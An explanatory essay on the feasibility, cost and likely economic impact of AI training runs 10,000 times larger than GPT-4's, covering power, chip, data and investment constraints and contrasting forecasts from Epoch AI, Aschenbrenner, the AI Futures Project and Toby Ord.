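# What training runs 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's could do, what they could add to the economy, and whether anyone would pay for them

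## What a training run 10,000 times GPT-4's compute would involve

Companies train large AI models by running arithmetic on specialised chips for weeks or months. The total amount of arithmetic is called the model's training compute. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fourfold a year, and models trained with more compute have so far generally been more capable. OpenAI used roughly 2e25 operations (a 2 followed by 25 zeros) to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. In 2024 the research institute Epoch AI investigated whether fourfold annual growth could last until 2030 and concluded that runs of about 2e29 operations, 10,000 times GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by then.

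A training run of this size could be feasible and still be unlikely. It would need hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of equipment, so whether it happens depends on what people expect the model to do, how much that would add to the economy, and who would put up the money beforehand. Researchers and economists disagree about all of this. The physical requirements are easier to establish, and the disagreements are hard to follow without knowing them.

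### Counting the arithmetic

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage, the model works through text (and increasingly images, audio and video) in small pieces called tokens, each a bit shorter than a word. It predicts the next token, and the training software adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, a grader scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Running the finished model for users is called inference. It uses much the same chips as training, so the two compete for hardware.

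The unit for all of this is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single addition or multiplication. For pretraining there is a handy rule:

C = 6·N·D

Training compute is approximately C = 6ND, where C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. For each token, the forward pass through the model takes about two FLOP per parameter, and the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters, takes about four more. Meta published the details of Llama 3.1 405B, so it can be used to check the formula. Its 405 billion parameters and roughly 15 trillion tokens give about 3.6e25 FLOP, close to the 3.8e25 in Epoch's records.

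A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to split it between a bigger model and more data. The usual starting point is DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, which recommended about 20 tokens of training data per parameter. By that rule, a run of 2e29 FLOP would train a model of about 41 trillion parameters on about 820 trillion tokens. Actual designs would differ, since many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, but these figures show the rough scale.

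What does the developer get for the extra arithmetic? The most regular answer comes from scaling laws, formulas that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. A simple one is

L = E + A·C^(−a)

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, because text is partly unpredictable. A is a constant that sets the size of the removable part, C is training compute, and the exponent a sets how quickly the removable part shrinks as C grows. Epoch, drawing on the Chinchilla results, assumes that the removable part is roughly inversely proportional to the 0.35th power of model size. Under the 20-token rule, model size grows with the square root of compute, so a is about 0.175, and multiplying C by 10,000 would cut the removable loss to about a fifth. That would be a large improvement in predicting tokens,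 but the estimate extrapolates far beyond the runs behind the original fit, and the formula doesn't measure whether the model would gain skills that people would pay for.

### Where the 10,000 comes from

The figure comes from extending the trend in training compute. The largest runs in 2024 used about 5e25 FLOP, and six more years of growth at 4× a year would bring that to about 2e29. This is about 4,000 times the compute of the largest 2024 runs and 10,000 times that of GPT-4, which was by then more than a year old.

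Epoch chose GPT-4 as the yardstick because going from GPT-4 to a 2e29 FLOP run would multiply compute by about 10,000, as going from GPT-2 to GPT-4 did. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, took about 2e21 FLOP and produced rudimentary text, while GPT-4 could solve many professional problems. Epoch suggested that similarly drastic advances might follow by the end of the decade, though equal ratios of compute need not produce equal gains in usefulness.

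The 4× growth rate is an estimate, and Epoch AI now estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5× a year since 2020, with a 90% range of 4× to 6×. At 5× a year, going from 5e25 FLOP to 10,000 times GPT-4's compute would take a little over five years instead of six.

### What could stop a run of that size

A trend can stop, so Epoch estimated how much of each scarce input a single developer could plausibly get by 2030. It then converted those amounts into FLOP, assuming training runs of two to nine months. The ranges below are 80% confidence intervals.

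| Constraint | Supply Epoch expected by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power, one campus | 1 to 5 GW | 1e28 to 3e29 | 500 to 15,000 |
| Power, several sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2e28 to 2e30 | 1,000 to 100,000 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 1e29 to 5e30 | 5,000 to 250,000 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6e28 to 2e32 | 3,000 to 10 million |
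| Latency | not a supply; a speed limit | 3e30 to 1e32 | 150,000 to 5 million |

Latency is the least pressing of these constraints. A model's layers have to run in order, and training has to finish one batch of data before it starts the next. Extra chips speed up the work within each step but can't make the steps overlap. Larger batches reduce the number of steps, but beyond a certain size they help little. Even so, the limit that latency sets on training compute is 15 to 500 times higher than the 2e29 FLOP this run would use.

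Data is the constraint Epoch was least sure about, and its range spans more than three orders of magnitude. The indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of distinct text, less than the 820 trillion required by the 20-token rule, and Epoch estimates that web text alone would limit a training run to about 8e28 FLOP. Images and video could make up the difference. There are perhaps 10 trillion images online and as many seconds of video, which at 22 tokens each would add roughly 400 trillion tokens. It is unknown whether a second of video is as useful for training as 22 tokens of text. Epoch left out synthetic data, which is text written by models to train other models. Synthetic data works where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and code, and Epoch roughly estimates that relying on it would double the compute required.

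The standard measure of chip supply is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one H100, the Nvidia chip that most developers were using in 2024. A 2e29 run needs about 16 million H100-equivalents for six months, or 30 million for three, if the software keeps them busy 40% of the time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) put all the AI chips delivered worldwide up to late 2025 at about 15 million H100-equivalents. In 2024, the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside each processor and the packaging that joins the two were in short supply. Raw silicon was plentiful, since 2 million H100s took only about 5% of what the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC could make on the relevant process. Epoch assumed that chip production would grow by 30% to 100% a year and chip performance by 44%, so total computing power would grow about 1.9× to 2.9× a year. According to Epoch AI's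 *AI scaling*, it has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024.

That leaves power, which Epoch expected to bind first. The requirement for a 2e29 run takes a few lines to derive. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100s. Each chip draws 700 watts, and the servers, networking and cooling around it raise the total to about 1,700, so the cluster needed 27 megawatts. A 2e29 run is about 5,000 times larger. Epoch then allowed for savings:

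- Chips improve in energy efficiency by 28% a year, or about 4× by 2030.
- Training moves from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, which doubles the arithmetic per watt.
- Runs last three times as long, about seven months against Llama's 72 days, and so spread the energy over more time.

The savings multiply to 24×. Dividing 5,000 by 24 gives about 208, and 208 times 27 megawatts is about 5.6 gigawatts (GW), which Epoch rounds up to 6. All US data centres combined were drawing about 20 GW on average at the time.

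The three savings are not equally safe. A developer may choose a shorter run, because a seven-month run commits it for seven months to methods its rivals may have improved on. Cutting the run to 72 days would triple the power requirement to about 17 GW. Longer runs supplied about a third of all growth in training compute since 2018, and Epoch AI has since considered what happens if that trend stops around 2027. Energy efficiency, however, may be improving faster than the 28% a year assumed here. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* gives a rate of roughly 40%, and six years at that rate would lower the requirement from 6 GW to about 3.5 GW, provided none of the faster gain comes from the switch to 8-bit numbers, which the calculation already counts. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) used a different method and produced a fairly close figure. It traced more than 500 clusters built since 2019, and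 according to Epoch AI's summary of the results, the largest machine of 2030 would draw 9 GW if its power needs kept doubling every year.

The expected power supply was tight for a run that needs 6 GW. A single campus could reach 2e29 FLOP only near the top of its projected range, where a 5 GW site would have to run for more than 300 days. For a run spread across several sites, Epoch projected 90 GW of US data-centre capacity in 2030, set aside 60 GW for ordinary internet and cloud services, and assumed that one developer might use about 8 of the remaining 30 GW. Chips were less of a constraint, since the median projection allowed 9e29 FLOP, more than four times the target.

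The distance between sites is less of a problem than the slow growth of power grids. Sites need to exchange updates only once per batch, and even on a fibre loop 11,000 km long, the delay would permit runs of about 6e31 FLOP. But new transmission lines in the United States take about ten years, the wait to connect a power station had reached five years, and transformers could take two. More money would not shorten these waits by much, and money was not the obstacle, since Epoch put the cost of supplying the power at about 40% of the cost of the chips.

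Epoch thought developers could raise the power limit. The United States added 250 GW of gas-fired capacity between 2000 and 2010, and a developer that planned three to five years ahead could commission its own plants. Chip factories might be harder to build quickly. The conclusion that power would run short first therefore rests on the forecasts utilities were making in 2024, and a determined buyer could add enough power that chips ran short first instead.

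### How far the largest runs have got

The leading developers do not disclose their models' training compute, so every figure for a recent model is an outside estimate. Epoch AI calculates compute from parameters and training tokens where a company has published them, and otherwise from the number of chips and the length of the run. When it has neither, it infers compute from benchmark scores. When Epoch tested this last method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimates that GPT-4 used 2.1e25 FLOP, a figure it labels low-precision.

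The largest run in Epoch's current summary is Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5e26 FLOP, or 25 times GPT-4's compute. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, about 28 months after GPT-4, which works out to growth of almost exactly 4× a year.

Grok 4 is now an old model, and the largest runs of 2026 were very probably bigger. Vladimir Nesov, an independent commentator on AI hardware, guesses 1.3e27 operations, or about 65 times GPT-4. A comment under *My picture of the present in AI* gives the reasoning. A leading developer had 1 to 2 GW of computing equipment in late 2025 and could have spared about 300 megawatts for one pretraining run. That is enough to power 200,000 H100s or 300,000 of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips, and either fleet can perform about 4e20 8-bit operations a second. Running for three months at 40% utilisation gives 1.3e27. This is an estimate of what the hardware would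 have allowed, and the developer might have used less.

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a piece on the jump in ability with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, found no reliable compute estimates for recent models. A new flagship model does not always use more training compute than the last. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less than it had used for GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute*. That comparison covers only the final run, and GPT-5 probably took more compute once experiments are included, since OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

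A 2e29 FLOP run would be 400 times larger than Grok 4's and about 150 times larger than Nesov's guess for 2026. If training compute grows 4× a year from either starting point, runs will reach that size around the end of 2029. So as far as outsiders can tell, the 2024 trend has held.

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the New Carlisle campus in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic, at about 1,037 MW of computing equipment in November 2026. That reaches the bottom of Epoch's 2030 range for a single campus four years early. The largest site under construction is Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, at 2,263 MW in 2028, or perhaps 2.7 GW with cooling. No campus that Epoch tracks comes near 6 GW, so a 2e29 run before 2030 would almost certainly have to span several campuses.

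Computing capacity per site is growing faster than power, because chips keep improving. Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In June 2026, it forecast that Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana would be the largest at the start of 2028, with 3.7 million H100-equivalents. Working alone at 40% utilisation, Hyperion would need a little over two years to perform 2e29 operations. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) calculates that the largest site in December 2025 could repeat GPT-4's training 23 times a month, and that Fairwater Wisconsin should be able to do so more than 225 times a month by the end of 2027. Fairwater would need almost four years for 10,000 repeats with the 16-bit numbers Lee assumes, or about half that with 8-bit numbers.

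### What the cluster would cost

Nobody has built a cluster for a 2e29 FLOP run, so any price is an extrapolation from something smaller. The most concrete starting point is New Carlisle, which has about 1.1 GW of power and $35 billion of capital cost, according to Epoch's summary. At the same cost per gigawatt, the 6 GW in Epoch's derivation would cost about $190 billion.

Nesov projects the growth of computing hardware year by year and estimates that a run of 2.2e29 FLOP would need 11 GW. That figure covers only the computing equipment, while Epoch's 6 GW includes cooling and other overheads, so multiplying New Carlisle's cost by ten, which gives $350 billion, would be too low. In *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, Epoch AI puts the typical cost at $44 billion per GW of server power, compared with about $30 billion per GW for the facility as a whole. At $44 billion per GW, 11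 GW of computing equipment would cost about $480 billion.

Nesov's estimate is $480 billion and Epoch's is $190 billion mostly because Nesov's run finishes in three months, while Epoch's takes about seven. Their hardware assumptions are similar. If Nesov's run were stretched to seven months and reduced to 2e29 FLOP, with the overheads added, it would need about 5.4 GW, which is within 10% of Epoch's figure.

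Another way to estimate the price is to count the racks needed. Nvidia's planned Kyber rack holds 576 processor dies, each capable of about 3e15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers, and Nesov calculated that 30,000 such racks could complete the run in four months. At about $12 million each, including the surrounding data centre, they would cost $360 billion. Both the number of racks and the price of each now look doubtful. With 8-bit numbers the same dies should run nearly three times as fast, so a little over 10,000 racks would be enough. But a rack of this type draws about 600 kilowatts, so $12 million per rack works out to only $20 billion per GW, less than half of what Epoch has found data centres to cost. Correcting both inputs gives a price of roughly $270 billion.

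In 2024, Epoch estimated that a three-month run would need 30 million H100-equivalents, which would cost about $200 billion if chip performance rose by 44% a year and chip prices by 10%. The chips for a six-month run would cost half as much. These estimates cover only computing hardware, which makes up about $30 billion of the $44 billion cost per GW. Buildings, cooling and electrical equipment would raise the three-month figure to about $290 billion.

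A reasonable estimate of the cluster's cost seems to be $200 billion to $350 billion, though a developer in a great hurry might spend nearly $500 billion. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, the most expensive site in Epoch's database in November 2025, should cost more than $100 billion when complete. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, once one developer's investment in compute reaches about $300 billion, the main constraint becomes building new chip factories, which takes four to five years. For a developer to have such a cluster in 2030, someone would need to have committed to the factories by about now.

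The run itself costs much less than these cluster prices because it uses the cluster for only part of the cluster's life. If the owner writes off the whole cluster over five years, seven months on the $190 billion cluster costs about $23 billion, and three months on the $480 billion one costs about $24 billion. The costs are similar because both runs use about the same amount of chip time. Electricity adds nearly $3 billion at the 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour that Epoch gives for data centres. An owner that wanted its money back in half the time would have to double the charge for the hardware. These figures exclude salaries and the experiments that come before a final run.

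"A $25 billion training run" and "a $300 billion training run" can therefore be the same run. The smaller figure is the one to compare with what the finished model earns. But someone has to raise the larger sum first, because no developer can rent this much idle equipment for a few months. The chips can serve customers or run experiments for the rest of the five years, and a company with enough demand for inference might build on this scale anyway and set the machines aside for the run.

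## The view that such runs would do much of human cognitive work and attract the money

Someone has to put up $200 billion to $350 billion before a 2e29 FLOP run can start. People who expect this to happen mostly reason from what the finished model would be worth. Their argument has five steps:

1. Models trained with more compute have reliably been more capable.
2. Another increase as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 is feasible by about 2030.
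3. The resulting model could do a large part of the cognitive work that people now do for pay.
4. Employers worldwide pay about $60 trillion a year for labour, so capturing even a small part of that would justify investing trillions.
5. Investors will see this and supply the capital.

Few people hold all five with equal confidence. Epoch AI, which made the $60 trillion argument in its 2024 feasibility study, called investment on this scale "at least plausible". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, was much more confident that year.

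### Aschenbrenner's count

Aschenbrenner made the argument in June 2024 in a long essay, *Situational Awareness*. Its first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, compares models with schoolchildren. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do any cognitive task about as well as a skilled person.) He ranks GPT-2 with preschoolers because it could string together a few plausible sentences but struggled to count to five. He puts GPT-3 at elementary-school level and GPT-4, which outscored most high-school students on their own exams, at the level of a smart high schooler. He admits that the comparison is highly imperfect, but he argues that another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 could well produce models as able as PhDs or other experts, and that people would pay a great deal for them.

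He also points out that people have badly underestimated scaling before. In 2021 the best models solved about 5% of MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, and its creators thought that larger models alone would not be enough. The best score reached 50% by mid-2022 and passed 90% by 2024.

To get a forecast out of this, Aschenbrenner counts orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Physical compute grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, or 3.2×. Algorithmic progress adds about as much again, because developers need less arithmetic each year to reach the same result. The product of the two is effective compute. For the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4, his figures give

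3,000 to 10,000 (physical) × 10 to 100 (algorithmic) = 30,000 to 1,000,000

and for the step from GPT-4 to the end of 2027,

100 to 1,000 (physical) × about 100 (algorithmic) = 10,000 to 100,000

His headline figure of 100,000 depends on the larger increase in hardware, a cluster costing $100 billion or more. He called that increase plausible, but thought a 100× increase was very likely.

He then adds a third kind of gain, "unhobbling", which comes from letting a model use abilities it already has, for example by working through a problem in steps before answering or by using software tools. He gives it no yearly rate, although the economic part of his forecast depends on it. Unhobbling would turn a chatbot into a "drop-in remote worker", an agent that a company could bring in much like a new employee. He thought models might be doing the work of AI researchers by 2027.

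All of this concerns 2027 and an increase in physical computing power of at most 1,000×. Aschenbrenner (2024) also extends the hardware trend to 2030, to a training cluster with 10,000 times the computing power of GPT-4's. He expects it to cost over $1 trillion and draw about 100 GW. That cost is roughly three to five times the previous section's estimate. The power draw is far above Epoch's 6 GW, mostly because Epoch allowed for savings.

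### Epoch's forecasts from benchmarks

School ages are a loose way to describe ability. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) instead tried to predict when AI would gain particular skills. Epoch states that the conclusions are the authors' own, but Google DeepMind, which commissioned the report, trains some of the largest models in the world.

Epoch's method is simple. It takes a benchmark, meaning a standard test on which many models have scores, and keeps only the models that were plausibly the best when they came out. It rescales the scores so that random guessing counts as 0 and a perfect result as 1. It then fits an S-shaped curve to the scores over time. The standard form of such a curve is

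s(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

where s is the rescaled score, t is the date, t₀ is the date at which the best model reaches 0.5, and k sets how steeply scores climb. Once the best models are well above guessing, the fit gives a rough date for a near-perfect score. Before that there is no slope to extend, so Epoch makes forecasts only for skills on which models had already begun to improve.

| Field | Test | When Epoch expected models to solve it |
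|---|---|---|
| Software | SWE-bench Verified: real, mostly small issues in open-source code | 2026 |
| Software | RE-Bench: research engineering tasks that take people about eight hours | 2027 |
| Mathematics | FrontierMath: problems up to expert level with checkable answers | As early as 2027 |
| Biology | PoseBusters: how small molecules attach to proteins | Within a few years |
| Biology | ProtocolQA: open-ended questions about laboratory procedures | By 2030 |

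Epoch bases its claims about weather forecasting on published comparisons and researchers' views. AI methods can already beat conventional forecasts of variables such as temperature and wind by 10% to 30%, and Epoch expects the next gains to come in predicting rare events such as hurricanes.

These trends suggest that by 2030 AI will write complex scientific software from a plain-language description, help mathematicians turn proof sketches into formal proofs, and answer difficult questions about biology experiments. Epoch regards this as a minimum. It also thought AI could plausibly prove a substantial new theorem without help before 2030, although this was one of the tasks on which AI had not yet improved much. AI was producing such proofs by 2026.

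Weather prediction hardly depends on enormous training runs. GenCast, one of the AI weather models that Epoch discusses, trained on 32 chips for five days. Many of the best results in biology have also come from specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. New drugs take about eight years to get through trials and approval, so nearly all the drugs that regulators approve in 2030 were already in trials when Epoch was writing. The case for a 2e29 run therefore rests mainly on software, mathematics and other desk work, where general-purpose models do the work.

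Even there, the least Epoch expects is that AI assistants will raise researchers' productivity by 10% to 20% on tasks that don't involve experiments. That would be valuable, but it is far from doing much of human cognitive work. In the most ambitious of Epoch's scenarios for larger effects, AI doubles output in half of all the tasks that people could do remotely, and GDP rises by 6% to 10%.

Epoch checked whether there would be enough hardware for AI to work on that scale. The world has about three billion workers, who work about a third of the time, and about a quarter of their tasks could be done remotely. Multiplying these gives the equivalent of 250 million people doing remote-capable work at any moment. If AI needed one H100-equivalent chip to replace each of them, it would occupy 250 million chips. Epoch projected that there would be about 600 million by 2030 and thought that at least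 half, or about 300 million, would go to inference. One chip per worker is a guess, and an agent that reasons for longer would need more.

### What Sevilla and Edelman expect from a run of 1e29

In a more speculative 2025 podcast from Epoch AI, director Jaime Sevilla and head of data Yafah Edelman said they expect the largest run of 2030 to use about 1e29 FLOP, or 5,000 times GPT-4's compute. Edelman thinks growth in training compute will slow from 5× a year to 2.5× or 3×, because developers will stop making their runs longer. Starting from Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP in mid-2025, those slower rates would still lead to runs of 8e28 to 2e29 FLOP by the end of 2030.

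Edelman expects a model of that size to be a competent agent that handles simple computer tasks consistently, quickly and cheaply, and gets confused much less often. Edelman and Sevilla both expect AI to be able to write essentially all code by then, but they disagree about what happens to programmers. Sevilla thinks companies will still want engineers to review most of the code. Edelman thinks engineers will soon see no point in reviewing code that is better than their own, and that customers will go to whichever firm charges less. Engineers would still decide what to build and how the parts should fit together.

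Sevilla also predicted that by the end of the decade AI would do most of the work of solving one famous problem in mathematics or physics, with mathematicians guiding it. Edelman would not have been surprised if AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, within five years. A proof found with AI arrived in November 2026.

Yet neither Sevilla nor Edelman expects a run of this size to automate all cognitive work. Sevilla forecasts that AI will be able to do every cognitive task as cheaply as a person by 2034, and Edelman by 2035, with a 90% range that starts in 2027 and ends in 2045 or 2050. Sevilla admits that the reasoning is crude. Some tasks will probably be harder to automate, perhaps those that require keeping track of a strategic situation or staying coherent over a long project. Automating them might take another 100× in compute, which is half as many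 orders of magnitude as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4. That would put full cognitive automation at around 1e31 FLOP, 50 times larger than a 10,000× run. On this view, a 10,000× run would produce a model that writes the code and does a lot of entry-level office work, while people manage it and do the rest.

### Sixty trillion dollars

Workers around the world earn about $60 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI. It argued in 2024 that if developers can build AI that effectively substitutes for these workers, investing trillions of dollars to capture even a fraction of those earnings makes economic sense, without counting any faster growth that automation might bring.

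The fraction could be small. Suppose investors spend $2 trillion on chips and data centres, write it all off over five years and want a 10% annual return. They would need about $530 billion a year after running costs, a little under 1% of $60 trillion.

Much of the $60 trillion pays for physical work, which a language model can't do, but leaving that work out doesn't weaken the argument much. Epoch's *AI in 2030* uses an estimate that 34% of US work tasks could be done remotely. Applying that share to the whole world is generous, but it would leave about $20 trillion, and $530 billion is still less than 3% of that.

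A more serious problem is that AI companies might not be able to charge anywhere near the $60 trillion that employers pay people. If several developers sell similar models, competition will push the price towards the cost of running them, and customers will keep most of the savings. AI could then replace a great deal of labour while earning its developers only a small share of what that labour used to cost.

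The argument also depends on AI being able to substitute for workers, and investors have to commit years before they find out whether it can. Epoch has described two ways the capital might arrive anyway. In GATE, its economic model of automation, investors look far ahead and weigh everything AI might eventually earn. If a large enough training run can automate all work, the best level of investment in this model quickly climbs to more than a tenth of world GDP. Edelman considers this the least realistic part of GATE. On Epoch AI's podcast, Edelman suggests that investors extrapolate only a year or two ahead and put in roughly ten times what the industry currently earns. Each tenfold increase in the build-out also takes a year longer than the one before.

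By Edelman's rule, an industry with $30 billion of annual revenue could raise $300 billion as long as its revenue kept growing, without anyone having to believe that AI will replace most workers. Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?* (2025) argues that revenue might well grow fast enough. On recent trends, the leading developers' revenue would reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, in line with the training clusters costing over $100 billion that the report projects. In 2024, Epoch AI had named some signs that could persuade investors along the way, including a new model earning over $20 billion in its first year and AI that could operate a browser and work independently in the background.

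### A forecast that does not need the 10,000× run

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, expects the decisive change much sooner. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecasts that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers choose to slow down. This means AI so capable that an AI company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. The update also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

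The largest training runs of 2027 will be far below 2e29 FLOP. Quadrupling Vladimir Nesov's guess for 2026 gives about 5e27 FLOP, or 260 times GPT-4's compute, and extending the trend from Grok 4 to mid-2027 gives about 400 times. So if this forecast is right, AI trained with roughly a thirtieth of the compute of a 10,000× run will be able to replace the people who build AI.

The group reaches this conclusion by counting effective compute and assuming that AI speeds up the algorithmic part. It first sets a threshold, the effective compute at which a company would sooner fire its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. The group used to base this threshold on time horizons, which the independent evaluator METR measures, but nobody knows how long a horizon would be enough. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) now prefer "uplift", the factor by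 which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. They subtract 1 from the uplift, so that no speed-up counts as zero, estimate how long the result takes to double, and extend the trend to the level they expect from full automation. For example, if engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, one doubling takes them to 2 times and the next to 3.

The forecast moved sharply in November because METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone is speeding up progress by about 1.7×, which is five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. As recently as August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 at 50%.

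This is a large change of view to base mainly on one outside estimate of one company. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3× to 3×, and at the low end AI would be contributing very little. The group's earlier scenario also predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they later raised that figure to about 75%.

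The disagreement with Epoch is about where better algorithms come from. Sevilla and Edelman think researchers probably find them mainly by running many experiments, some very large. If so, adding researchers, human or artificial, would achieve little without more chips, and progress would slow when growth in compute slowed. Edelman accepts that if this is wrong, something like the ending of *AI 2027* would follow soon after AI can do the research.

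If AI labour arrived early, developers could raise money for the 10,000× run more easily, because they could show investors what that labour was worth before paying for most of the cluster. They might also no longer need a run that large, though a company with thousands of AI researchers would have plenty of other uses for the chips.

### Is an equal step in compute an equal step in usefulness?

Everyone who compares a 2e29 FLOP run with the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 assumes that multiplying compute by 10,000 again would improve models about as much as it did the first time. This is the weakest premise in the argument, because there has been only one such step between models that people could use, and compute was not the only thing that changed. By Aschenbrenner's own count, better algorithms contributed another factor of 10 to 100, and unhobbling added more.

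The scaling law from the previous section, by which each such step cuts the removable error to about a fifth, offers little reassurance either. If GPT-2's removable error was 1, GPT-4's would be 0.2 and the next model's 0.04. The first step removed 0.8 and the second would remove 0.16. The ratio is the same, but the absolute improvement is a fifth as large, and an employer can't work out from the formula whether the ratio or the absolute improvement matters.

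Epoch AI's benchmark forecasts don't settle the question either, because they plot scores against dates, not compute. They predict scores in 2030 if everything behind recent progress continues, but they can't isolate what the largest runs contribute. When Epoch AI compares scores directly with compute, on a test of PhD-level science questions called GPQA, compute accounts for a little under half of the variation between models (R² = 0.45).

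Some evidence from 2025 was also discouraging. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, observed that developers had completed several runs much bigger than GPT-4's, and that none had brought a very large jump. Progress on METR's time horizons was perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate, but steady.

Defenders of the premise can reasonably answer the complaint about missing jumps by pointing out that a model with ten times GPT-4's compute is only a quarter of the way, in orders of magnitude, to one with 10,000 times, so it shouldn't be expected to feel like as big an advance as GPT-4 did. Epoch AI compared the improvement in GPT-4.5, one of the first models known to exceed GPT-4's scale, with the usual gain from tenfold compute, which had recently been 14% on GPQA and 19% on hard mathematics problems. GPT-4.5 beat the earlier GPT-4o by about 20%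 and 26% on these tests, which Epoch considers roughly what scaling should produce.

Proponents can also accept that algorithms accounted for much of the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-4, because algorithms are still improving. A 2e29 FLOP run would come about seven years after GPT-4, compared with four years between GPT-2 and GPT-4. At Aschenbrenner's rate of half an order of magnitude a year, seven years of algorithmic progress would amount to about 3,000×, far more than the 10× to 100× of the earlier step. Some of these improvements also seem to need scale before they work. Epoch's example is reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to think at length before answering. Many researchers had predicted that something like this would be necessary, and it arrived once models were large enough for the training to succeed.

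Small reductions in error can matter a lot in long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 100-step task without a mistake about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will do so about 90% of the time. A later improvement in prediction could therefore be much smaller than an earlier one and still be the one that makes a model reliable enough to employ.

These replies make a large second step quite likely, but they don't show that it would be large in paid work. The reply about algorithms also weakens the case for compute, because a developer with better methods might get much of the benefit from a smaller run. Epoch itself does not use scaling to predict when AI will match skilled people at every cognitive task. Models improve on tests researchers have managed to write, and those tests may leave out the parts of people's jobs that are hardest for AI.

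## The view that more compute brings limited gains and slow economic change

Sceptics give two independent reasons for doubting that a model trained with 2e29 FLOP would soon do much of the world's paid work. The philosopher Toby Ord thinks each improvement in models takes a very large increase in compute, so even an enormous run might bring only a modest gain. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who study AI's effects on society, expect models to keep improving quickly but think companies, professions and regulators will need decades to make full use of them.

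### A million times the compute to halve the error

Ord set out the argument about capability in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. It re-examines the graphs that persuaded many people that scaling works. In 2020 OpenAI plotted the loss of its language models, their error in predicting the next token, against training compute, and the points followed a falling straight line. But both axes are logarithmic, and the compute axis covers many orders of magnitude while the loss axis covers only about half of one. Ord finds that reducing the loss from 6 to 3 took a million times as much compute.

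The formula behind that line is L ∝ C^(−0.05), where L is loss and C is compute. Halving the loss therefore takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute. A 10,000-fold increase would reduce the loss by a factor of 10,000^0.05, or about 1.6. Ord told the 80,000 Hours podcast that one more halving would need another million-fold increase, and that at the halving after that, "probably it's game over".

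Ord thinks better algorithms don't change this relationship. They cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold each year, but the next improvement still requires multiplying compute by as much as before. He is right about the exponent, but the savings compound. Over seven years they would reach about 2,200×, and together with 10,000 times the compute they would reduce the loss 2.3-fold, compared with 1.6-fold from the extra compute alone.

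### Why the published exponents differ

Other published exponents are about three times larger than Ord's, and they look much more encouraging.

| Exponent | Source | What it describes | Effect of 10,000× compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | OpenAI, 2020 | The whole loss | Falls 1.6-fold |
| 0.15 | DeepMind's Chinchilla study, 2022 | The removable part | Falls about fourfold |
| 0.175 | Epoch AI's assumptions | The removable part | Falls fivefold |

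Most of the difference comes from the third column. OpenAI's formula has no floor, so it wrongly implies that enough compute would bring the loss to zero. DeepMind estimated a floor of 1.69 and measured how fast the rest shrinks. If DeepMind's formula is right, someone who ignores the floor will see an exponent of

0.15 × (L − 1.69) / L

At a loss of 2.5, this is about 0.05, so one set of models can produce both exponents. The two teams also used different text and set up their runs differently, so their exponents are only roughly comparable.

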